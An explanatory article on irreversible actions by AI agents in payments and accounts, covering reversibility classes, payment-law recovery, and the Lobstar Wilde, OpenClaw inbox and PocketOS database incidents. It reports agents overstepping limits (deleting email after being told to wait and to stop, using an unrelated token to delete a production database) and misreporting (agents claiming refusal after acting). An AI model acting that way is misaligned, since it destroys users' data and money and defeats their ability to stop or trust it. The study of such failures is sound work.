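# Irreversible actions by AI agents on accounts and payments, and how they can be tested

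## What makes an agent's action irreversible

An AI agent is software, built around a language model, that carries out a task over several steps instead of only answering a question. People now let agents buy goods, move money, tidy mailboxes, change account settings and write to other people. A user can undo many of an agent's mistakes, for example by removing an item from a shopping cart or moving an email back to its folder. Other mistakes are irreversible, because money has gone to someone else or a stranger has read a message.

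There is no settled definition of an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, instead lists common features: agents plan with some independence and take multiple steps towards a goal that a user has set. They act through tools, because a language model by itself produces only text. A tool is a program, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment interface, that the model can call by writing a request in an agreed form. This request is known as a tool call. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes what happens next: the tool's response is added to the conversation as a new message, and the model then produces the next step.

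A side effect is any change that a tool call makes outside the agent's own working memory, whether or not the user wanted it. OpenAI's examples include buying tickets, sending emails, deleting files and widening access permissions. They also include requesting a web page whose address contains the user's private data, although this looks like only reading. An agent's error differs from a chatbot's because its side effects change something outside the conversation. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a chatbot's user reading a wrong answer, noticing the error and discarding it, with nothing changed outside the conversation.

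### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy running shoes in size 42 for no more than 120 euros. The agent opens a shop's website, searches and reads the results. The shop's server may log the visit, but nothing the user would care about has changed. Next the agent puts a pair in the cart. This is already a side effect, since the server now stores a cart entry, but the agent can undo it by removing the entry. Then it fills in the delivery address and the card details. If it has picked size 24 by mistake, it can still correct the error with a click or two.

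When the agent presses the button that places the order, the browser sends the shop a single request with the cart, the address and the payment details. This request is the commit point, the step after which the user can no longer withdraw the effect alone. The shop has an order, the card's bank has a payment to approve, and a warehouse worker may soon pack the size 24 shoes. The user can still ask for a cancellation or post the shoes back, but the outcome now also depends on the shop.

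*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) identifies seven points in an agent's working loop where a supervising system could step in. The point called "action commit" is the last at which such a system can stop an action without having to compensate for it afterwards. Existing systems check actions there most often, because it coincides with the interface through which the tool call leaves. But Tallam notes that, so late in the loop, the checking system has little information about what the agent meant to achieve. For example, an order for one pair of shoes in size 24 looks normal to a checker without access to the user's instruction.

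A purchase can have more than one commit point. If the shop is fraudulent, the harm comes from exposing the card number, which a web page can transmit while the agent is still filling in the form.

Returning an agent to an earlier step does not undo a purchase it has made. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into its context, which software can always cut back to an earlier step, and the state of the world, which software can restore only in part. Restoring only the context can also lead the agent to repeat an action. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes how an agent restarted from a saved checkpoint can produce a slightly different version of a request it has already sent, which the outside service then treats as new. In the shoe example, the user would get two orders.

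A refusal also counts only if it comes before the commit point. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents recognise when not to act, reports that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Anyone who read only the closing message would think such an agent had been careful.

### Three classes of action

An action is reversible if the user or the agent can fully restore the earlier state. It is compensable if nobody can erase it, but it can be offset by a second action, such as a refund, usually with some loss. It is irreversible if nobody on the user's side can restore the earlier state or adequately offset the change. Putting shoes in a cart is reversible. Ordering them from a shop that accepts returns is compensable. Ordering a pair with the user's name stitched into the heel is irreversible, or close to it, because the shop will not take them back.

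The phrase "on the user's side" means that an action doesn't count as reversible just because someone else happens to undo it. If a stranger receives a mistaken payment and sends it back, the payment was still irreversible, because neither the user nor the agent had any way to get the money back.

Zhai and colleagues put similar classes into algebraic form, borrowing from database theory. Write exec(*a*) for the effect of carrying out action *a* on the world. The action is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that

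exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id,

where id stands for "no change": carry out the action, then its inverse, and the world is as it was. A compensable action has no such inverse, only a compensating action that leaves the world in an acceptable state. For an irreversible action no compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive; their examples are a settled financial transaction and unique data deleted without a backup. They conclude that once an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with what the user wants, no algorithm can satisfy the user in full. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so this is more a clarification than a discovery. It is a useful one all the same, because it implies that a better model or a better planner cannot lower the cost of an action already taken. Developers can lower that cost only by changing the tools, for instance by adding a cancellation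 call to a shop's interface, or by moving irreversible steps to the end of the task. The order of steps matters because, as *Designing for Doubt* observes, an early irreversible action narrows every later correction. An agent that starts a trip by buying a non-refundable flight has also fixed the dates of the hotel and the meetings.

These classes do not measure how harmful an action is. Sending a thank-you note to the wrong colleague is irreversible but trivial. As Waghmare and Sufi (2026) note in *Can You Undo It?*, a compensable action can do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

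Their own scheme has five levels: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover, and irreversible. They applied it to 536 tools that agents can call, and their draft catalogue labels 115 of them irreversible, though this doesn't measure how often agents call such tools. Sufi then reviewed a selection of the labels with AI assistance. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The review is weak evidence about which labels are right, because a single co-author was approving suggestions made mostly by AI, and the two present it as such. Some disagreements came from different assumptions about whether an outsider had observed the change and who could perform the recovery, which can't be determined from a tool's name.

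In a small experiment in the same work, Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs containing unsaved text. Text in a plain text box came back in their Chromium and Firefox set-ups but was lost in their Safari set-up. Text in a rich-text editor did not come back in any of them. The browsers differed in version and in method of automation, so the result does not rank them, but it does show that the same tool call can be reversible on one machine and irreversible on another.

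### What the class depends on

An action's class depends on who holds the changed state, how long the change can still be undone, what undoing it costs, and whether another person has already acted on it.

The first factor is who holds the changed state, because that determines who has to agree to restore it. Users need no one else's agreement to restore a file on their own laptop, but an order sits in the shop's database, a payment in the records of two banks, and an email in someone else's mailbox. Ding and colleagues argue that outside effects often have no literal undo because the agent does not own them. Only 27 of the 435 works in their survey expose any mechanism for rolling back an agent's state or actions. Even when the change is on the user's side, it matters who has to reverse it. OpenAI tells its models to prefer steps that the assistant can easily reverse itself over steps that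 the user would have to reverse.

The window is the time during which an action can still be undone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which grades twelve classes of agent action, rates a trade within a cancel window as partially reversible and the release of a wire transfer as irreversible. In practice, whether a mistake can be undone depends on how much of the window remains when somebody notices it. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a user asks for the ingredients of a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The ticket is refundable at first, but the user finds out only when it is too late for a refund.

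Cost is a matter of degree, so someone has to draw a line. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, a system that checks tool calls before they run, draw it with numbers. An action with an exact inverse scores *w*, a weight between 0 and 1 for how confident the person who wrote the entry is in it. If the inverse works only under some condition, such as a deadline, the score falls to zero when the condition fails. A compensable action scores

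*w* × (1 − *w*<sub>loss</sub>),

where *w*<sub>loss</sub> stands for what the compensation leaves unrepaired, such as a cancellation fee. Irreversible actions score zero, and a sequence of steps gets the score of its weakest step. The system blocks anything below 0.80. With full confidence, then, a loss weight of 0.1 passes and a loss weight of 0.3 does not. The arithmetic is exact but the weights are hand-set judgements, and a fee that one user would shrug off may be prohibitive for another. Strictness has a price as well: in simulated customer-service tasks the gate raised the average task score in only eight of eighteen combinations of model and domain.

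Other people's actions can make an agent's action irreversible, even when the undo is technically perfect. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the user or agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. In one of their tests, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its state before the agent acted, but it also destroyed the other person's row.

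### Five hard examples

Some mail services hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses "send". With a ten-second undo, the commit point is the end of the ten seconds, and the action is reversible until then. This helps a person who spots a mistake at once, but it does little for an agent that has moved on to its next step, unless another program checks the message in the meantime. Researchers disagree about how to classify the email after the ten seconds. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, since the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible even if someone later deletes the message. Each classification fits some emails, since a correction adequately offsets a wrong meeting time but not a salary list sent to the whole company.

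Buying a refundable ticket is a standard example of a compensable action, but only until the refund deadline. Even then, a full refund can leave the user worse off if the right flight has become more expensive in the meantime. Cancelling a ticket by mistake can be worse, because it releases the seat, and once another traveller has bought it, neither the user nor the agent can get it back.

A user can undo the deletion of a file only if a backup contains the latest version and the user can reach it. If only the company's IT department can reach it, the deletion is compensable, but it takes someone an afternoon of work. Restoring a saved copy can also erase other people's later work, which Waghmare and Sufi tested with edited files. Restoring the whole copy worked in all four test files when nobody had touched them since the agent's edit, but it erased a colleague's work in all four when the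 colleague had since changed a different paragraph. A more careful procedure merged the saved version with the later changes and kept the colleague's work, but it did not act when both edits fell on the same line.

The recovery address of an account is the email address to which a service sends a reset link when the owner cannot log in. An agent can change it with one form and change it back with the same form. The change stays reversible if the agent mistyped the address and no such mailbox exists. If the new address belongs to a thief, however, the thief can request a reset link, set a new password and lock the owner out, after which only the service can restore the account. The change has then become harder to undo without any further act by the agent. This is a good reason to treat access changes as more serious than the steps for reversing them suggest. Waghmare and Sufi place them in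 "hard to recover", and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* rates altered permissions as irreversible.

Disclosing a password is irreversible because nobody can make the recipient forget it, but the user can make the password worthless by changing it. Changing it before anyone has logged in compensates for the disclosure almost completely, provided the user did not use the same password elsewhere. If an intruder logs in first, they keep whatever they read or copied before the change. This remedy is not available for information that the owner cannot replace, such as a medical history.

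### The testing problem

These same properties make irreversible actions hard to test. Performing the action in a test causes the harm the test is meant to detect, because the payment leaves the account or the stranger receives the email. An agent that goes wrong in one purchase out of a hundred will usually get the first few dozen right, so measuring its error rate takes hundreds of real orders. Testing in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions from having any effect outside, may leave out consequences such as a shop refusing a return, a deadline passing while the user is asleep, or someone reading a message and acting on it. Waghmare and Sufi could measure whether an old file or database was restored, but they used synthetic local data, which excluded outside observers. An agent may also behave differently in a simulation than it would with real accounts. OpenAI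 instructs its models to act as if side effects were real even when they are probably in a simulation, but acknowledges in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect its instructions.

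## A mistaken payment: the Lobstar Wilde transfer and the ways money can be recovered

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holding of a cryptocurrency named after the agent to a stranger who had asked for a few hundred dollars. News outlets valued the holding at between $250,000 and $442,000, and neither the agent nor its owner could take it back. Much of the evidence is public, because the agent posted about its actions on X and the payment was made on a blockchain, a shared ledger of transactions that anyone can read.

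### From the wallet to the transfer

Nik Pash, an employee of OpenAI, built the agent with OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents. On 20 February, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he announced that he had given it a wallet holding $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. A crypto wallet stores the secret key that signs payments, so any program that can use the key can spend the money. Pash said he wanted the agent to become a millionaire, and he told it to make no mistakes. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, posted afterwards under the name pashpashpash, he described looser instructions, which told the agent to be itself and have fun. He had also advised other developers to shape an agent's personality instead of telling it what not to do. Neither source mentions a cap on the size of a single payment.

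Strangers soon created LOBSTAR, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency whose price depends almost entirely on public attention). They gave the agent's wallet about 5% of the supply and directed the trading fees to it. When someone begged for money in reply to the agent on X, it routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sent that person the tokens and posted a mocking remark.

Pash traces the mistake to a crash. On the morning of the transfer, he found that the agent had been idle for over six hours. A tool call with a name longer than 200 characters had entered the conversation, and the model provider rejected every request that contained it. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw normally prompts the agent to write important facts to disk and then summarises the conversation. But the summary requires a working call to the model, so this safeguard never ran. Pash had to start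 a new session. The agent's files survived, but only the old conversation recorded that the wallet held about 52 million tokens the agent had not bought. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its earlier messages, and it relearned its routine of giving tokens away but not the wallet's balance.

An X user called "treasure David" then asked for 4 SOL, saying that his uncle had a tetanus infection caused by a lobster. By Pash's account, the agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and only then checked its balance. It found 52 million tokens, mistook all of them for the new purchase and sent them. HodlFM, a cryptocurrency news site, reports a transfer of 52.4 million tokens at 16:32 UTC. Pash learned of it when people on X began tagging him.

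Ding and colleagues describe restarted agents that send the same order twice. In the Lobstar Wilde case, the restarted agent made one payment that was far too large, because it had recovered information about its past activity but not about how much it owned.

### What the blockchain record can and cannot establish

The blockchain records the sending and receiving addresses, the number of tokens, the time of the transfer and the recipient's later sales. It does not record what the agent was trying to do, so every explanation of the mistake comes from other sources.

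The agent posted that it had tried to send a beggar four dollars and had sent its entire holdings by accident. The request was for 4 SOL, which was worth more than $300, so the post misstates the intended amount, either by mistake or as a joke. The post is also text that a language model wrote after the transfer, not a log of the steps that led to it. Pash's retrospective is better evidence, since he could read the session files and describes a specific sequence of faults. Part of it can also be checked on the blockchain, which would show whether the agent bought $300 worth of tokens shortly before the transfer.

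An X user named Branch suggested a rival explanation, that the agent misplaced a decimal point. In this version, it tried to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and sent a thousand times as many because two currencies use different numbers of decimal places. This is conjecture, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Branch's post gives nine decimal places for USDC, a digital dollar, but on Solana USDC has six and SOL has nine. More importantly, the agent sent everything it held, which a three-place error would produce only by coincidence. Pash's account explains this directly. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the transfer to a misreading of the request. But the entry is labelled "AI generated", and on Pash's account the agent read the request correctly and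 misread its own balance.

Some X users suspected a publicity stunt, but HodlFM found no public confirmation. Trading fees went to the agent's wallet, which provided a motive, and by the end of the day the wallet held over $300,000. But a genuine mistake would have brought in the same fees if it had attracted as much attention.

The reported values differ mainly because the price moved so quickly. HodlFM's article gives $441,788 at the time of the transfer, while the agent's own post gives a quarter of a million. Oramas (2026), in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, also gives $250,000. A Ukrainian report from ITC.ua, *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar*, explains the $442,000 figure as the value after the story had spread and the price had risen. This fits HodlFM's report that the market value of all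 LOBSTAR tokens fell to about $600,000 after the recipient sold and then rebounded to more than $8 million, since 5% of $8 million is $400,000. The value at the moment of the transfer was therefore more likely about $250,000.

The recipient got much less than either sum. He sold all the tokens within about fifteen minutes for roughly $40,000. A quoted value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, but a large sale drives the price down as it proceeds. Many memecoins trade against a pool that holds some of the token and some of another currency. If the pool holds *x* tokens and *y* dollars, a common pricing rule sets the price at *y*/*x* and pays a seller of *d* tokens

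*y* × *d* / (*x* + *d*).

The seller thus receives a fraction *x*/(*x* + *d*) of the quoted value. Selling tokens quoted at $250,000 for $40,000 returns 16%, which under this rule happens when the seller sells about five times as many tokens as the pool held. The estimate ignores other people's trades during those fifteen minutes, but it explains how one side can lose $250,000 while the other gains $40,000. The recipient therefore could not have repaid the full loss from what he received.

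The fees that later reached the wallet did not make the transfer reversible, since they came from traders reacting to the story. Pash might in principle have sued, because courts can order people to return money they received by mistake, but he would first have had to find out who treasure David was.

### The same mistake in five payment systems

If the agent had used a bank account or a card, its owner would have had other ways to try to recover the money. Suppose a user in the United States asks an agent to pay a repair shop's bill of $320, and the agent pays $3,200. Settlement finality is the moment when the payment system's rules no longer allow a payment to be cancelled. Its timing varies widely between systems, and in some, a bank can still take the money back after the shop has received it.

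| Payment system | When the payment becomes final | Who can return the money | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain | Usually within seconds or minutes | The recipient | None |
| Credit card | The shop is usually paid within days, but a dispute can take the money back for months | The shop, or the card issuer through a chargeback | 60 days from the statement under US law; often 120 days under card network rules |
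| US bank debit | After the deadline for returns has passed | The shop, or the user's bank if the debit was unauthorised | 5 banking days for a correction by the shop; 60 days for an unauthorised consumer debit |
| US wire | When the receiving bank's account at the Federal Reserve is credited | The recipient's bank, if it agrees | No guaranteed time for a recall |
| US instant payment | On settlement, within seconds | The recipient, after a request between the banks | No guaranteed time for a return |

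On a blockchain, no operator can cancel a payment once the network has confirmed it. The issuers of some tokens, including the largest digital dollars, can freeze them, but the user would first have to persuade the issuer to act. A freeze stops the recipient from spending the tokens but does not by itself return them. In practice, the user depends on the recipient's goodwill or on a court.

A card payment offers more chances to recover the money. The card issuer approves the charge within seconds, but the shop normally collects the money later and can cancel the charge until then. After that, the shop can issue a refund, and if it refuses, the user can ask the issuer for a chargeback. The issuer sends the charge back through the card network to the shop's bank with a reason code, and the shop's bank takes the money from the shop. The shop can respond with evidence, such as the invoice and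 the order, and the network decides if the two banks still disagree. Under Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, the user has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to report a billing error in writing. The issuer must then acknowledge the report within 30 days and settle it within two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days. A chargeback is promising for the overpaid repair bill because the invoice shows the correct amount.

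In a bank debit, the shop pulls money from the user's account through the Automated Clearing House, a US payment network. If the amount is wrong, the shop can send a reversal within five banking days. The user's bank can also return a consumer's debit for up to 60 days after settlement, but the user must state in writing that the debit was unauthorised or did not match the authorisation. That statement is hard to make if the agent entered and approved $3,200, because the shop then collected the authorised amount. When a consumer reports an error, the bank has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it credits the account in the meantime.

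Wires are the hardest bank payments to recover. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code is a model law on business payments and wires, which a law-firm alert on Mondaq describes as in force in all fifty states. It lets the sender cancel an order only if the request reaches the bank in time for the bank to act before accepting the order. After the recipient's bank has accepted, section 4A-211 allows cancellation only if that bank agrees or a rule of the payment network permits it. Even then, the order must have been unauthorised, or the sender must have mistakenly paid twice, paid someone not entitled to the money, or paid too much. The $3,200 payment qualifies as paying too much, but the recipient's bank may still refuse.

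A recall can therefore turn into a lawsuit. In August 2020 staff at Citibank, using confusing software, wired nearly $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon when they meant to send an interest payment of less than $8 million. Some lenders kept about $500 million. A trial court ruled for them in 2021, and Citibank won only on appeal, in September 2022. Consumers have no firm right to cancel a domestic wire, but federal rules let them cancel most transfers abroad within 30 minutes of paying, unless the recipient has already collected the money.

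Instant payments are as fast as blockchain transfers but go through banks. In the United States they run mainly over FedNow, operated by the Federal Reserve, and RTP, operated by the bank-owned company The Clearing House. Both make a payment final within seconds. The user's bank can request the money back, and the recipient's bank can then ask its customer, who may refuse. Even if the money is not returned, the user's own bank may owe a refund. If a thief makes an instant payment from a consumer's account, the bank generally has to refund the consumer even though it cannot pull the money back. Whether a user is owed a refund for an agent's payment therefore depends largely on whether the law regards that payment as unauthorised.

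### Why permission can defeat a claim for a refund

American law on unauthorised payments mainly protects people from theft. A mistaken payment by an agent is not theft, because the user gave the agent access, so the user or the merchant usually bears the loss. The details depend on the kind of payment.

Regulation E, a federal rule, covers electronic transfers from consumer bank accounts, including those made with debit cards. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. It excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished the access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The CFPB, the federal agency for consumer finance, defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account.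 A password or stored card number given to an agent probably fits this definition.

Under the official commentary on the regulation, a consumer who gives an access device and some authority to a family member or co-worker is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority, until the bank has been notified. SHAZAM's *Reg E and Unauthorized EFT Claims*, a guide from an American debit network, gives the example of a friend who borrows a card to buy one missing ingredient and also buys a few things for themselves. Under the commentary, the bank owes no refund for the extras. The Mondaq alert describes such transfers as presumed to be authorised. The regulation's wording is stricter, because a presumption can be rebutted with evidence, whereas this exception removes the transfer from the definition of an unauthorised transfer altogether.

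It is less clear whether the exception covers software. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, according to the text collected by Lexaris, and an AI agent is neither. If a company runs the agent on its servers, a bank can argue that the consumer gave the access device to that company. If the user set up the agent and runs it on their own laptop, the bank can argue that the consumer started the transfer. Either argument would defeat the claim. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, supports the second argument by analogy, because it allows an "electronic agent" to form a binding contract even if no human being reviewed the terms. Both arguments are much weaker when an attacker has stolen the credentials or taken over the agent. HodlFM describes one such case, in which an attacker broke into the control panel of the trading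 bot aixbt and made it send $106,200 worth of Ethereum.

Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. It defines unauthorised use as use by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and without benefit to the cardholder. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone may act for them. A shop that receives the right card number, name and delivery address from an agent has some reason to believe this. The official commentary leaves authority to state law, and courts have been strict with cardholders who lent their cards. In *Martin v. American Express*, decided in Alabama in 1978, a man had lent his card to a business associate and, by his account, allowed him to spend up to $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held that the cardholder had authorised the use and could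 not rely on the $50 limit.

Regulation Z gives cardholders another route that does not depend on authority: they can dispute a charge for goods that they or their "designee" did not accept, or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The Mondaq alert predicts that some buyers will use this wording when they simply dislike an agent's choice, and that merchants will bear the loss in practice. This is plausible, but the text gives merchants a good reply. If an agent orders running shoes in size 24 and the shop sends size 24, the shop has delivered what was agreed. The commentary also excludes complaints about the quality of goods the buyer has accepted. A shop could also argue that the agent was the user's "designee" and accepted the service on the user's behalf.

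Under Article 4A, permission may not matter. A business and its bank usually agree on a security procedure, such as a code or a digital signature, for confirming payment orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, section 4A-202 makes the order binding on the customer whether or not anyone authorised it. The customer can avoid this by proving that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who obtained access through a source it controlled. A company that connected an agent to its own payment system would find this very hard to prove.

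Article 4A also contains two provisions that could help a company, but only if it uses them before the mistaken order. The bank must respect a written agreement or instruction that restricts which orders it may accept, so a customer can tell its bank to refuse anything above a certain amount. Under section 4A-205, the parties can also agree on a procedure for detecting errors, such as a second confirmation for unusually large sums. If the customer follows the procedure but the bank does not, and the procedure would have caught the mistake, the customer need not pay the excess.

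A separate legal article on Mondaq uses "misauthorized" for the difficult disputes, in which a genuine agent used a real permission from the user but the result is still not what the user wanted. The user, the merchant, the payment company and the platform that runs the agent may each hold only part of the evidence. In the article's example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated condition but has a one-hour connection, during which the passenger has to clear customs and check in the bags again. The user can say that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, and the platform can say that nobody stated it. No payment statute resolves this dispute, so the outcome depends on the contract terms and the records.

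Under Article 64 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. Article 73 normally requires the bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the payer has up to 13 months to report it. The directive has no counterpart to the American exception for a person who was given the access device, and a record that the correct card or code was used does not necessarily prove consent. This gives users of agents more room to argue that they agreed to pay €320, not €3,200. Banks can reply that the user consented by letting the agent confirm payments, or that handing over the credentials was gross negligence, for which the payer bears the whole loss. How courts will apply these rules to agents is not yet settled. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 follow the same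 structure.

European rules are less helpful once a payment counts as authorised. A payer generally cannot revoke an order after the bank has received it, and an instant payment in euros must arrive within ten seconds. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the recipient's name matches the account number before a transfer, which can catch a wrong recipient but not a wrong amount. If the account number itself was wrong, the bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money but is not liable for the mistake. Direct debits in euros are an exception, because a consumer can usually reclaim one within eight weeks without giving a reason. The corresponding British guarantee covers errors by the bank or the company collecting the money, but not an agent's error.

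Since October 2024, Britain has also required banks to reimburse many consumers who were deceived into making bank transfers of up to £85,000. An agent's own mistake falls outside the scheme because nobody was deceived. A begging message with an invented story might count as fraud, but the rules were written for people who were tricked, and it is unclear whether they apply when the story was told to a person's software.

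For purchases, cancelling with the seller can be more useful than any of these. Consumers in the EU and the UK have a right to cancel most online orders within 14 days of receiving the goods. They do not have to show that anyone made a mistake, so it does not matter that an agent placed the order. Exceptions include custom-made goods and travel or event bookings for a fixed date.

### Who agrees to pay for an agent's error

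Where the law leaves the loss with the user, a company can still promise to cover it, but few do. The comparison site Finder reviewed the terms under which Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull let customers use AI trading agents. All five place the risk of a bad or unintended trade on the customer, according to the review, which Boston 25 News carried. The US Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects up to $500,000 per customer, does not cover a trade that an agent places by mistake, because its role is to replace assets that go missing when a brokerage fails. Some of the five firms offer a separate account with a spending cap, which limits the loss but does not compensate for it. Some banks have begun to add provisions about agents to their terms.

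American Express promised more on 14 April 2026, when it announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, which will "in the future" protect cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the conditions. The cover applies to US credit cards that the company issues itself. The agent must be registered with American Express and must have sent it a record, approved by the cardholder, of what the cardholder wanted. An error is a purchase that departs from this record. The cardholder must first try to return the goods where possible. A successful claim covers the full price and other reasonable costs that follow directly from the error. The company may change the terms or suspend purchases by agents at any time.

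The most important condition is a record of the user's instructions, because a dispute about what the user meant then becomes a comparison between two documents. In October 2026 American Express published Intent Intelligence, its method for making such a record. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) describes a system that stores instructions such as the merchant and the maximum budget, which the cardholder approves before the agent receives a payment credential. Inc. Russia reports an example from Hannah Bozian, a vice-president at American Express, in which a customer asks for white Nike trainers in size 9 and the agent picks Adidas. American Express could then stop the payment before it goes through. In the same way, a $3,200 payment would fail if the stored limit were $320. The Lobstar Wilde transfer would not have qualified for any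 cover, since no card was involved.

The cover protects users least when they give agents the most freedom. American Express warns that it may reject claims if the instruction was subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. It is easy to check an order against a request for size 42 running shoes for no more than 120 euros, but not against a request for comfortable shoes. Laurence Booth, who spent 16 years at American Express and now runs the payments company Trust Payments, welcomed the scheme but told ABC Money that working out what a customer actually wanted remains one of the industry's hardest questions.

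Cardholders cannot rely on the protection yet either. etailment's *American Express* (2026), a German trade report of 19 October, says the company confirmed that Intent Intelligence had no live integrations, and the full terms of the protection are still to come. Its cost is also hard to predict. Inc. Russia reports that American Express has seen no rise in disputes over purchases by agents, but Fortune (2026) described the use of such agents in April as relatively limited, so there have been few purchases to dispute.

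## A deleted inbox and a deleted database: changes to accounts and stored data

When an agent damages an account or a database, recovery depends on whether an earlier copy survives and who can access it. In two incidents in early 2026, agents deleted data without being asked to, although both were subject to written rules that should have prevented it.

### The inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran OpenClaw, the program behind Lobstar Wilde, on a Mac mini. In February 2026, when it was already archiving old email in some of her accounts, she asked it to check another inbox. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", an instruction the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

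Yue had told the agent to ask first, but it could act without her approval. It could run commands on the computer, including ones that searched her Gmail and moved messages to the trash. Her screenshots include a command labelled "nuclear option", meant to trash every message older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then told it to stop, and finally typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands until she ran to the Mac mini and killed its processes.

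Yue blamed compaction, in which OpenClaw summarises a long conversation. The emails an agent reads count towards the conversation's length. She wrote that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the summary left out her instruction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that a rule stored in the agent's memory file would have survived compaction.

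This explanation is plausible but incomplete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, but she did not know whether she had missed one. Compaction also does not easily explain why the agent ignored her new messages. The program may have held them until the current run ended. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw treats a plain "stop" as a built-in command, so her longer messages may have reached the model only as ordinary text.

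When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it said that it did and that it had violated the rule, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Her question restated the rule, so the answer does not show that the agent still had the original instruction while it was deleting her emails.

The damage was probably smaller than the headlines suggested. The agent reported trashing and archiving hundreds of emails, while Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, said it had deleted Yue's entire inbox (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days and archived ones indefinitely, so Yue could probably recover most of them, though she doesn't say in her published posts whether she did.

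Yue had in effect tested the agent by running the same workflow for weeks on a "toy" inbox. But that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so no number of runs on it could have revealed this fault.

### The database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and customers. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the agent in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes the task as routine work in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes.

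The agent ran into login details that did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the hosting company Railway. This required a token, a kind of long password that a program sends with its requests, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume that held the production database, which PocketOS's customers relied on. Railway deleted the volume and the backups stored with it without asking for confirmation. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds.

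Nobody had time to stop the deletion. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether the data was recoverable. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

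Railway later recovered everything, Abdelwahab writes in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the deletion had only made backups look unavailable in the control panel. He implies that the recovered data came from these off-site copies. Neither Crane nor the agent could reach them, so for the people on the user's side, the deletion was as irreversible as a payment to a stranger who might choose to send it back.

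Crane had not told the agent to ask before deleting volumes, but the agent did have a general rule. In an explanation it wrote afterwards, it quoted an instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. The rule's purpose clearly covers the deletion, but its wording does not, because git is a program that tracks versions of code and a deletion request to Railway is not a git command. Crane calls the explanation a confession, but a model wrote it after the event, which is also the weakness of Lobstar Wilde's post about its transfer. The request and the token are better evidence, and Railway's account of both agrees with Crane's.

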